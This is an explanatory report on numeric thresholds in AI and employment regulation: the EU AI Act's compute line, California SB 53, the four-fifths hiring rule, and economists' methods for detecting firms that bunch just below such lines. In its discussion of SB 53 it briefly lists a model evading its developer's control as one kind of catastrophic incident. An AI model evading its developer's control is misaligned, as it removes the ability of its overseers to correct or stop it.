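# Numeric Thresholds in AI Rules and How They Are Gamed

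## What a numeric bright line is and where AI rules draw one

A numeric bright line, or numeric threshold, is a fixed number in a rule that decides, without further judgement, whether a duty or presumption applies. Speed limits and voting ages work this way, as do many rules for artificial intelligence. The best-known AI example is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless the developer shows otherwise. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, so the threshold is ten trillion trillion steps.

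### The parts of a threshold

A threshold has five parts: a quantity to measure, a cut-off, someone to measure it, a time of measurement, and a consequence. In the EU's case the quantity is training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify this choice on the grounds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers want to control, which here is the power of the most advanced models to do large-scale harm.

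The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before a big training run starts, because they budget for it in advance. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. Otherwise, the developer must keep tracking compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because later training adds to the same total.

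A developer whose model crosses the line takes on extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. The duties took effect before the Commission could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

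Only the duty to notify is a bright line in the strict sense, because it follows from the number alone. The classification is a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws from a fact unless the party shows otherwise. A company can argue in its notification that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, citing actual or forecast test results, and the European Commission then decides. The company carries the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply until the decision is made. Pointing to safeguards does not help, since the Commission takes the view that a well-guarded model still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

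### Three jobs a number can do

A number in a rule can decide who the rule covers, raise a presumption, or decide whether an activity may go ahead. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations mainly raises a presumption, while California uses its numbers to decide coverage. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU figure. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer, and the statute has no procedure for arguing otherwise. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model they deploy and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those whose combined revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state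 summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

New York adopted the same pair of numbers in an amended statute signed in March 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier-AI law. The compute threshold in the two American states with known figures is ten times Europe's, which greatly reduces the number of models covered. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and far fewer above 10^26.

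The oldest number that bears on AI comes from hiring. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines (EEOC, 2024) compare the share of applicants an employer selects from each race, sex or ethnic group. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. A screening tool that passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women has a ratio of 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The employer then has to show that the procedure is a valid test for the job, so this threshold too creates a presumption. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the same law may apply to selection tools that use AI.

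The guidelines may soon be rescinded. A Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found their framework inconsistent with Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a rescission proposal for review.

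Lawyers separate rules from standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. A judge or official settles the content of a standard, such as a duty of reasonable care, when a case comes up. The word "generally" in the hiring guidelines makes the four-fifths rule a mixture of the two. Agencies may find adverse impact at a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and they may disregard a ratio below 0.8 if it rests on a handful of applicants. The EU has a softer threshold of the same kind at 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech stays outside the category if it does nothing else well, and a versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can fall inside it.

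Older safety fields use numbers to decide whether an activity may go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable". The closest equivalents in AI are the thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies and US export limits on chips, which require a seller to have a licence once a chip's processing score reaches a set level.

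How much a firm gains by staying on the favorable side of a threshold depends on the threshold's legal effect. A developer that stays under California's 10^26 threshold is outside the statute, and state officials have no power to bring it back under the law. A developer that stays under the EU's 10^25 threshold avoids the automatic duty to notify, but the Commission can still designate its model. An employer with a ratio of 0.81 has some reassurance but could still face a discrimination claim.

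### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI sort the thresholds for frontier AI by what they measure. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safety measures. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute.

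These metrics differ in how closely they relate to harm. Compute is easy to count and forecast, but it only roughly predicts what a model will be able to do. Capability is a better guide but still an incomplete one, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Risk is what matters, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for scrutiny and some precautionary security, but never as the only basis for deciding whether a risky activity goes ahead. They recommend capability as the main trigger for stronger safeguards, up to and including a pause. Risk thresholds, in their view, should mostly help companies set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model's abilities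 could lead to harm, and then estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

They discuss how a risk limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is hard to refute because the estimation methods are so immature. Compute is a poor guide to harm, but Rijo describes it as "easy to count and hard to fake" and says this is why legislators favour it.

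In 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that regulators had not yet used capability thresholds. California has since written them into law, but leaves developers to set them. Large developers that pass the 10^26 line must publish how they define and assess their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. California defines that as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. By Koessler and colleagues' definition, this is half of a risk threshold, because it sets a number for severity but leaves likelihood to a standard, "foreseeable and material".

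The companies use different names for their own thresholds. Rijo lists AI Safety Levels at Anthropic, "High" and "Critical" thresholds at OpenAI, and Critical Capability Levels at Google DeepMind. Most of these describe an ability in words. The company introduces a number when it chooses a test and decides what score counts as meeting the description.

### The main thresholds compared

| Threshold | Metric | Cut-off | Consequence | Who measures |
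|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule (US hiring) | A group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate | Below 0.8 | Evidence of adverse impact; employer must justify the procedure | Employer, from its own records |
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP | Notification, presumption of high-impact capabilities, extra safety duties | Developer, by estimate before training |
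| California SB 53 | Training compute; annual revenue | Above 10^26 operations; above $500 million | Transparency and incident reports; above the revenue line, a public safety framework | Developer |
| US chip export limits | Processing performance of the chip | Score of 4,800 or more in the October 2023 rules | Seller needs a licence for certain destinations | Chipmaker or exporter |
| Company capability thresholds | Tests for dangerous abilities | Levels that each company defines | Stronger safeguards or a pause | Developer, sometimes with outside testers |
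| Harm threshold in SB 53 | Deaths and serious injuries, or property damage, in one incident | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Defines the catastrophic risk that large developers must assess | Developer, by forecast |

In every row, the party that bears the duty also does all or much of the measuring. Regulators can partly make up for this. US agencies may infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no records and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest. The Commission may fine a developer that fails to notify. In California, the Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered and whether a developer could know its own status before training begins. The second consideration favours compute over capability as a measure, since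 nobody can test a model that does not yet exist.

### Gaming and outdated thresholds

A numeric threshold can miss a dangerous model because someone games the threshold or because the threshold is outdated. Gaming means changing the measured number to avoid a duty without reducing the harm the rule is meant to prevent. An outdated threshold misses its target because technology has changed, not because anyone tried to avoid it.

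Two companies could train equally capable models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, just under the EU line. One might have planned a bigger run, cut it back to avoid notification, and made up the lost capability in ways the count leaves out. The other might have found a more efficient way to train, without considering the threshold. The law would miss both models, but the remedies differ. Lowering the line to 5 × 10^24 would catch both companies today, but the first would plan its next run around the new number, while the second would stay caught until training methods improved again.

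Lawmakers have planned fairly openly for the thresholds to become outdated. The European Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. California's yearly review has the same purpose. The state's legislature also wrote in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

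Provisions against gaming widen the measurement or let officials consider evidence beyond it. California counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot stay under the line by splitting the work into stages. For decades, the hiring guidelines have let the EEOC find adverse impact even when the ratio is above four-fifths, if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants of one race, sex or ethnic group. Without that clause, an employer could discourage all but the strongest women from applying, select most of the few who did, and pass the four-fifths test.

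Changing a number because of a rule is not always gaming. An employer that drops a pointless test that screened out women raises its ratio, which is the rule's purpose. A developer that trains a smaller, weaker model to avoid the paperwork is also responding to the threshold, but its model poses less risk. The number can get worse while the conduct improves. A recruitment drive may bring in many more applicants from a minority group, with a wider range of qualifications, and so lower that group's selection rate. The guidelines allow for this.

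Motive is hard to see from outside, and a single model or chip just under a line proves little, so the pattern across many cases is more informative. If firms are gaming a threshold, cases should cluster just below the point where the cost of complying jumps, whereas if the threshold is merely out of date, capable models should be scattered at various distances below it.

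## Why firms stop just short of a threshold, and how researchers detect it

Economists call a threshold a notch when the cost of complying jumps there. Tax brackets, labour laws and car standards had notches long before AI rules did. Economists have worked out why firms stop just short of notches and how to measure the resulting clustering, which they call bunching.

### The notch model

Suppose a firm is choosing the size, c, of a workforce, a product or a training run. The value to the firm, v(c), rises until c reaches the best size, c∗, then falls. A rule imposes a cost, K, on every firm that goes above a threshold, T.

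A firm whose best size is at or below T can ignore the rule. A firm whose best size is above T has two options worth considering. It can go ahead with c∗ and pay, which leaves it with v(c∗) − K, or it can stop at T, which leaves it with v(T). Any size between T and c∗ would be a mistake, because the firm would pay the whole of K and still not have the size it wants. So the firm stops at T whenever

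v(c∗) − v(T) < K.

The left-hand side is the value that the firm gives up by staying small.

Suppose the threshold is 100 units and crossing it costs a firm $4 million. Suppose also that a firm loses $10,000 times the square of its distance, in units, from its best size. Being 10 units away then costs $1 million, and being 20 units away costs $4 million.

| Firm's best size | Loss from stopping at 100 | Cost of going above 100 | Size the firm chooses |
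|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | None | None | 95 |
| 105 | $0.25 million | $4 million | 100 |
| 115 | $2.25 million | $4 million | 100 |
| 120 | $4 million | $4 million | Indifferent between 100 and 120 |
| 130 | $9 million | $4 million | 130 |

Now suppose 50 firms have best sizes of 91, 92 and so on up to 140. Without the rule, a chart of their sizes is flat, with one firm at each size. With the rule, the 19 firms that would have chosen 101 to 119 join the firm already at 100. The chart then has a spike of 20 firms at 100, no firms from 101 to 119, and one firm at each size from 120 up (if the indifferent firm, at 120, goes ahead).

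Even a small cost produces some bunching. If K fell a hundredfold, to $40,000, the range of firms that stop at the threshold would shrink only tenfold, from 20 units to 2, because a firm loses very little by giving up the last few units before its best size. The range widens if firms can recover some of the lost value without crossing the threshold. With K at its original $4 million, if the loss fell to a quarter, every firm with a best size between 100 and 140 would stop at 100. An AI developer could reduce its loss in this way by offsetting a smaller training run with improvements that don't count toward the threshold.

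The gap above the threshold exists because the cost jumps there. If the cost instead rose gradually from zero at 100, a firm whose best size is 105 would pay little to grow to that size. This is the argument for replacing notches with slopes.

In real data, the gap just above a cutoff is rarely empty. In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) studied income tax in Pakistan, where the average tax rate jumped at each cutoff. Someone who earned slightly more than the cutoff could take home less than someone who earned slightly less, so nobody who understood the tax and could freely adjust their income would choose to be in the gap. The number of people who were there anyway gives a measure of what economists call frictions, such as inattention or a salary that is hard to change. Frictions reduce bunching, so Kleven and Waseem used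 this number to estimate how strongly taxpayers would have responded without frictions.

### Counting the excess

Japan's fuel-economy standards are an unusually clear case. Carmakers had to meet an average target that depended on the weight of their cars and became easier in steps as weight rose. Until 2008, the target for a car dropped from 13 km per litre to 10.5 when its weight reached 1,520 kg. A company with a car slightly below a threshold therefore had a reason to add weight.

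Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used government data on every new vehicle sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, covering between 1,100 and 1,700 configurations a year. They counted the vehicles in each 10 kg weight bin and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins that began at a threshold. They then extended the curve across those bins to predict how many vehicles would have been there without the threshold, and subtracted that prediction from the actual count to get the excess.

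This first estimate is too high. Without the rule, the extra vehicles at a threshold would have been lighter, so the bins just below it are emptier than they would otherwise be and the fitted curve runs too low. Ito and Sallee raised the curve until the predicted total matched the actual total, recalculated the excess, and repeated the process until the excess stopped changing. They assumed that each extra vehicle had moved up from the weight class immediately below. Some may have moved further, so their estimate of the added weight is a lower bound.

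At 1,520 kg they found 285 more vehicles than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number, and an average weight gain of 115 kg. Across the whole market, they estimated that the policy led carmakers to make about 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg. Fitting a more or less flexible curve barely changed the result.

The best evidence that the rule caused the bunching is that the spikes moved to the new thresholds when the government introduced new, narrower weight classes in 2009. An engineering reason for building cars at exactly 1,520 kg could not explain that move, though it might have explained the old spikes.

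The spikes in Japan were also confined to the single 10 kg bin at each threshold, because carmakers can control weight precisely. Where firms have less control, the excess spreads over several bins, and researchers usually decide by eye how wide a range to leave out of the fit, which gives them some influence over the estimate.

### The density test

A simpler method tests only whether the distribution has a break at the threshold. It comes from work on regression discontinuity designs, in which researchers estimate a policy's effect by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, such as students who barely passed and barely failed an exam. The comparison relies on luck having put people on one side or the other, so it fails if people can choose their side.

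*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2008) proposed a test for this kind of manipulation. The researcher draws a fine-grained histogram of the measured number and smooths it separately on each side of the cutoff. The smoothed curves' heights at the cutoff are f₋ on the left and f₊ on the right. The test divides the difference ln f₊ − ln f₋ by its standard error. If nobody is manipulating the number, the difference should be zero apart from chance.

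McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives and found no break at the winning line, as one would expect when no candidate can control the result to within a few votes. He did find a clear break in roll-call votes on the House floor, where party leaders can count the likely votes beforehand and bargain for the last few.

A density test can also miss manipulation, particularly when there are few cases near the cutoff. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests on data from 36 published studies, and more than 44 percent of the tests could not rule out a 50 percent upward jump at the cutoff. Rijo reports 33 AI models at or above the EU threshold, which is a very small sample for a density test, so finding no break at a compute threshold would be weak evidence that developers were ignoring it.

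### What can look like bunching

A cluster can also appear at a threshold when nobody is responding to the rule, for example because the threshold is a round number. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) found that wages cluster at round figures even in administrative records, so the clustering can't be explained by survey respondents rounding their answers. If a law took effect at a round hourly wage, a spike at that wage would not by itself show that employers were responding to the law.

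Checking where the clustered cases came from can help researchers distinguish a response to a rule from a preference for round numbers. A notch pulls cases from one side only. Dube and colleagues found about as many wages missing from above a round number as from below it, and they attribute this mainly to employers who do not bother to set pay exactly. Researchers can also check whether similar clusters appear at other round numbers, or in places where the rule does not apply.

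Research papers show two further causes. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect. The first cause is that significant results are easier to publish. This may tempt a researcher whose p-value comes out at 0.12 to try other versions of the analysis until one falls below 0.05. That practice, known as p-hacking, is the second cause.

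For *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. The surplus was 10 to 20 percent of the tests that narrowly passed. They concluded that researchers had been choosing specifications that gave significant results.

The pattern could also arise because journals reject papers with insignificant results. The 2016 paper argued that such selection could not produce two humps in the distribution under certain conditions, but *Corrigendum* (Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can. In their example, no researcher cheats and no real effects exist, but journals publish every significant result and only a tenth of the rest. The published results then have one peak at zero and another exactly at the significance threshold. Roodman and colleagues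 still think that selection alone is unlikely to explain the real data. Researchers face the same difficulty wherever they see only the cases that someone chose to publish or sell.

Rounding can create a false cluster too. To test for significance, a reader can divide an estimated effect by its standard error and see whether the ratio exceeds 1.96. If a paper reports an effect of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02, the ratio is 2.00, just above the threshold. But because both figures are rounded to two decimals, the true ratio could be anything from 1.4 to 3.0, and many papers that report small rounded numbers will appear to have a ratio of exactly 2.

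*Methods Matter* (Kranz and Pütz 2022) corrected for this in a later dataset by Brodeur and two other economists. The evidence of p-hacking at the 5 percent threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time in an affected group and an unaffected one. It remained for instrumental-variable studies, which use an outside source of variation to isolate a cause. In a reply under the same title, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) acknowledged that the bunching for difference-in-differences studies was now smaller and called this their "shakiest finding", but noted that the other results had held up.

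### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, create a profit-sharing plan and report monthly on its employment contracts. Collective dismissals also become more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect using tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size in a regular pattern that forms a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. In France, the line breaks because there are too many firms with about 46 to 49 employees and too few with 50 to 58, and it then resumes at a lower level. The United States, which did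 not have these laws, had no such bulge. French firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. The next year, 12 percent of them had exactly 49 again, while 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of firms with 52 kept the same number.

Garicano and colleagues estimate from the shape of the break that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. They use the same reasoning as the notch model, except that K grows with firm size, because the implicit tax applies to every worker once a firm crosses the threshold. A firm that is indifferent between stopping and crossing would have about 59 employees if it crossed. At that size, the estimated cost of the laws is roughly €13,900 a year. Company accounts suggest that growing from 49 to 59 employees adds about €13,500 in profit, so the gain and the cost are nearly equal, as they should be for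 an indifferent firm.

Hiring the fiftieth worker costs surprisingly little, about a fifth of one average annual wage. This fits the earlier point that a small jump can produce visible bunching. The 2.3 percent figure is less certain than the break itself, because it depends on how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows. When Garicano and colleagues tried other assumptions, the implied tax ranged from 0.7 to 5.9 percent.

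### Four kinds of response

A spike just below a threshold looks much the same on a chart however firms produced it. They can change the thing being measured, how it is measured, or which category it falls into, or they can split it up or adjust its timing.

A French employer that stops hiring at 49 workers and a chipmaker that designs a processor to fall just under an export limit both report accurate numbers, because they have changed the actual workforce or chip. Whether such a change is gaming depends on whether it reduces the harm the rule addresses. Ito and Sallee cite evidence that American livestock farms have downsized to stay below the point where stricter federal rules begin, and a smaller farm presumably produces less waste. But a French firm that stays at 49 leaves its workers without the works council the law is meant to provide.

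Other firms change the measured value without changing what it measures. P-hacking works the same way, since the researcher varies the test while the effect under study stays the same. A French employer could do this by lying about its headcount. Garicano and colleagues doubt that many do, partly because the French state employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. Firms near the threshold also changed in ways they had no reason to fake. Just below 50 employees, annual hours per worker were about 3.6 percent higher than expected and investment per worker rose as well, which suggests that firms were using longer hours and more equipment instead of hiring.

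Changing the category means moving to a class where the limit is easier or does not apply. The Japanese carmakers did this by adding weight, whose only regulatory value was to put the car in a class with a lower target. Firms can also change category without approaching a numeric threshold. The US Clean Air Act imposes restrictions in counties with too much pollution and exempts small firms. Ito and Sallee cite a study which found that firms moved to unregulated counties but did not adjust their size. A bunching test on firm size would have missed this response.

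One way to stay under a threshold is to split something large into smaller parts. A French business that wants 50 workers could set up two companies with 25 each, though it would have to file separate accounts, show that the companies operated autonomously and accept some loss of control. Splitting does not fully explain the spike at 49, because Garicano and colleagues also found it among independent firms. When they counted each parent group and its subsidiaries as one firm, the break at 50 became less pronounced, so some groups probably do split.

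Firms can use timing to game a threshold when the rule measures something only on certain dates. The French tax headcount is an average of the counts on the last day of each quarter, so delaying a few hires past the end of December has little effect. Japanese carmakers did not have to meet each new standard until its target year, but Ito and Sallee found that they responded earlier.

An audit can catch a false headcount, but it won't help against a firm that really has 49 workers. To detect splitting, a regulator has to add up the parts.

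### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The notch model predicts where firms will position themselves relative to a threshold, but not whether the measured number will remain a good guide to what the rule is meant to control. Two observations from the 1970s address that question.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. People often shorten this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The original is more exact, since it concerns a relationship between two quantities, one that officials can observe and one that they want to influence. The relationship may have held in past data because nobody had a reason to change the first quantity without the second. Once a rule gives people that reason, the old data are no longer a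 guide.

The French records show this on a small scale. Productivity generally rises fairly steadily with firm size. But just below 50 employees it is higher than this trend would predict, because some firms of that size would have grown without the law. This makes headcount a less reliable guide to productivity near the law's threshold.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, made a broader claim at about the same time. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the social process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law is about the loss of information, but Campbell also warned that the activity itself may get worse. For example, a Japanese policy for saving fuel led carmakers to build heavier cars, which burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people on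 the road. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the added weight causes 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

Campbell's law also implies that corruption increases with the stakes, much as a higher K leads more firms to stop short of the threshold in the notch model. Reynaert and Sallee, in *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, found that gaming of cars' fuel-consumption ratings rose sharply after governments introduced aggressive reforms. They also found that because gaming a rating costs less than improving a car, buyers received some of the saving through lower prices. They estimate that this benefit outweighed the harm to buyers from choosing cars based on misleading ratings, although it did not reduce the carbon emissions that the ratings understated.

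## The four-fifths rule and hiring software tuned to pass it

A Japanese carmaker had to add weight to a car to reach an easier target, and a French employer has to stop hiring to stay at 49 workers. A company that makes hiring software can change its number far more easily, by retraining a model, checking the result on old data and trying again. That number is usually the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8.

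### A rule of thumb for enforcement

US courts recognise a kind of discrimination called disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it. In a lawsuit, the applicants must first show that a practice screens out their group disproportionately. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicants can still win by showing that an equally effective alternative would do less harm.

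The four-fifths rule concerns only the first step. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which several federal agencies issued in 1979 to explain the guidelines, gives the example of an employer that hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the white rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the ratio for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact, since 0.80 is not below the threshold.

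An employer below the threshold has to validate its procedure by producing evidence that the procedure measures or predicts job performance, which an employer above the threshold usually doesn't have to do. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim describe validation as complex and costly, and argue that this gave employers a strong incentive to avoid scrutiny. In the notch model, the cost of validation and the risk of an investigation make up K, the cost of crossing the threshold.

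The agencies meant the 0.8 threshold as a "practical means" of keeping their attention on serious discrepancies, not as a definition of discrimination. They chose it over a test of statistical significance because such tests often miss large real differences when an employer hires few people. A ratio above 0.8 is also not a safe harbour, meaning a legal guarantee against liability. The Supreme Court observed in 1988 that the rule had given courts only a rule of thumb. Federal appeals courts have since let cases proceed with ratios above the threshold and rejected cases with ratios below it, as Raghavan and Kim document.

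Under the guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the EEOC and the other agencies look first at the overall ratio for a job's selection process. If it is acceptable, they usually do not examine the individual stages, so an employer can offset a test that screens out one group with a later stage that favours it. But the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an acceptable overall ratio is no defence when rejected applicants sue over a particular test.

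### Two employers on the wrong sides of 0.8

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. The table shows two invented employers, one small and one large.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 of 120 (50%) | 6,000 of 12,000 (50%) |
| Women selected | 38 of 100 (38%) | 4,250 of 10,000 (42.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Result under the four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
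| Gap between the rates, in standard errors | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Extra women needed to match the men's rate | 12 | 750 |

The significance test again divides the gap by its standard error, which here is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for everyone together, the result is

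z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

For the small employer, p is 98/220, or 0.445, and the standard error is 0.067. The gap of 0.12 is 1.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, so it is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the employer had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 40/50, or exactly 0.80, and the employer would have passed.

The large employer passes the four-fifths rule. Its gap is smaller, at 7.5 percentage points, but that is more than 11 standard errors, which practically rules out chance.

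An official could get both cases right by applying the guidelines' exceptions for small samples and significant differences, but software that checks only whether the ratio is at least 0.8 would misjudge them. A federal appeals court considered a real case like the large employer's in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), which involved a drug test that more than 98 percent of Black police officers and more than 99 percent of white officers had passed. The ratio was close to 1, but the city had tested thousands of officers over eight years and the difference was statistically significant. The court refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive.

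At a small employer, chance alone often produces a failing ratio. If 50 men and 50 women apply and each has a 20 percent chance of selection, one sex's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's more than half the time.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2 percent of white and 1.5 percent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 percent and 73 percent. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only half a percentage point, while the second passes with 0.81 despite a gap of 17 points. Any screen that lets through at least 80 percent of every group will pass, even if it rejects one group far more often than another. The agencies recognized this problem in 1979. The EEOC gave the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, and supposed that this would disqualify 10 percent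 of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of others. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would have treated that as adverse impact.

### From checking decisions to building models

Courts and agencies use selection rates to look back at what happened to real applicants. Raghavan and Kim's main point is that developers of hiring software use the same figures in advance, as a target. An ordinary machine-learning program looks for the model that predicts most accurately. A program that enforces the four-fifths rule looks for the most accurate model f that satisfies

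(lowest group's selection rate under f) / (highest group's selection rate under f) ≥ 0.8.

If the most accurate model already meets the condition, the condition has no effect. If it doesn't, and every step towards equality reduces accuracy, the program will select a model with a ratio at or barely above 0.80, for the same reason that French firms stop at 49 employees. A developer who chose 0.8 because it appears in the guidelines will therefore tend to produce models with ratios at or just above the threshold, whether or not anyone intended to game it.

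The simplest way to meet the four-fifths rule would be to set a lower pass mark for the group with lower scores, but Congress banned this for employment tests in 1991. Computer scientists have proposed methods that use applicants' race or sex during training but not when the finished model scores someone. Raghavan and Kim report that these methods have not been widely adopted. Vendors instead tend to build a model, compare selection rates across groups, remove the data that contribute most to any significant difference, and rebuild until the model passes.

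Repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes the four-fifths test can make hiring fairer. If a model gives weight to a hobby that is more common among men and unrelated to the job, removing the hobby raises women's selection rate without losing useful information. But a developer can pass the test either by finding and fixing the reason women score badly or by deleting columns until the ratio of selection rates is high enough. Traditional test designers, mostly industrial psychologists, also checked selection rates in advance, but they used judgement to weigh them against evidence of validity. Automated tuning replaces that judgement with a fixed condition, and the developer may never learn which other models were available.

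A misreading of the law helped spread the 0.8 threshold. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how researchers in algorithmic fairness turned one piece of a legal procedure into a general "disparate impact" metric, which popular software toolkits then included. A developer who runs such a tool on a lending or housing model gets a figure with a legal name, although the guidelines cover only employment and the agencies that wrote them expressly declined to define discrimination by the four-fifths rule.

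### What 18 vendors said

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. The products included questionnaires, recorded video interviews and computer games. Most of the companies trained their models on data about an employer's existing staff. The paper compiled each company's public statements about how it built its models, whether it had validated them and what it did about bias.

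Most of the vendors mentioned bias, often that of human recruiters, but few gave details of their own methods. Those that made concrete claims about removing bias focused on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. HireVue, which sold video interviews, described removing the indicators that contributed to adverse impact and testing the model again. Pymetrics, which sold games, released its code for comparing selection rates, which included significance tests as well as the ratio. There was much less public evidence that the assessments predicted performance, even though the guidelines call for evidence of validity when a test has an adverse impact.

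The study relied only on public statements, so it is good evidence of which standard vendors thought their customers wanted to hear about, but weaker evidence of what their models did. Outsiders have rarely seen more. One exception is a 2021 audit of pymetrics by Wilson and colleagues, but several co-authors were on the company's staff, and the audit also used the four-fifths rule as a measure of compliance.

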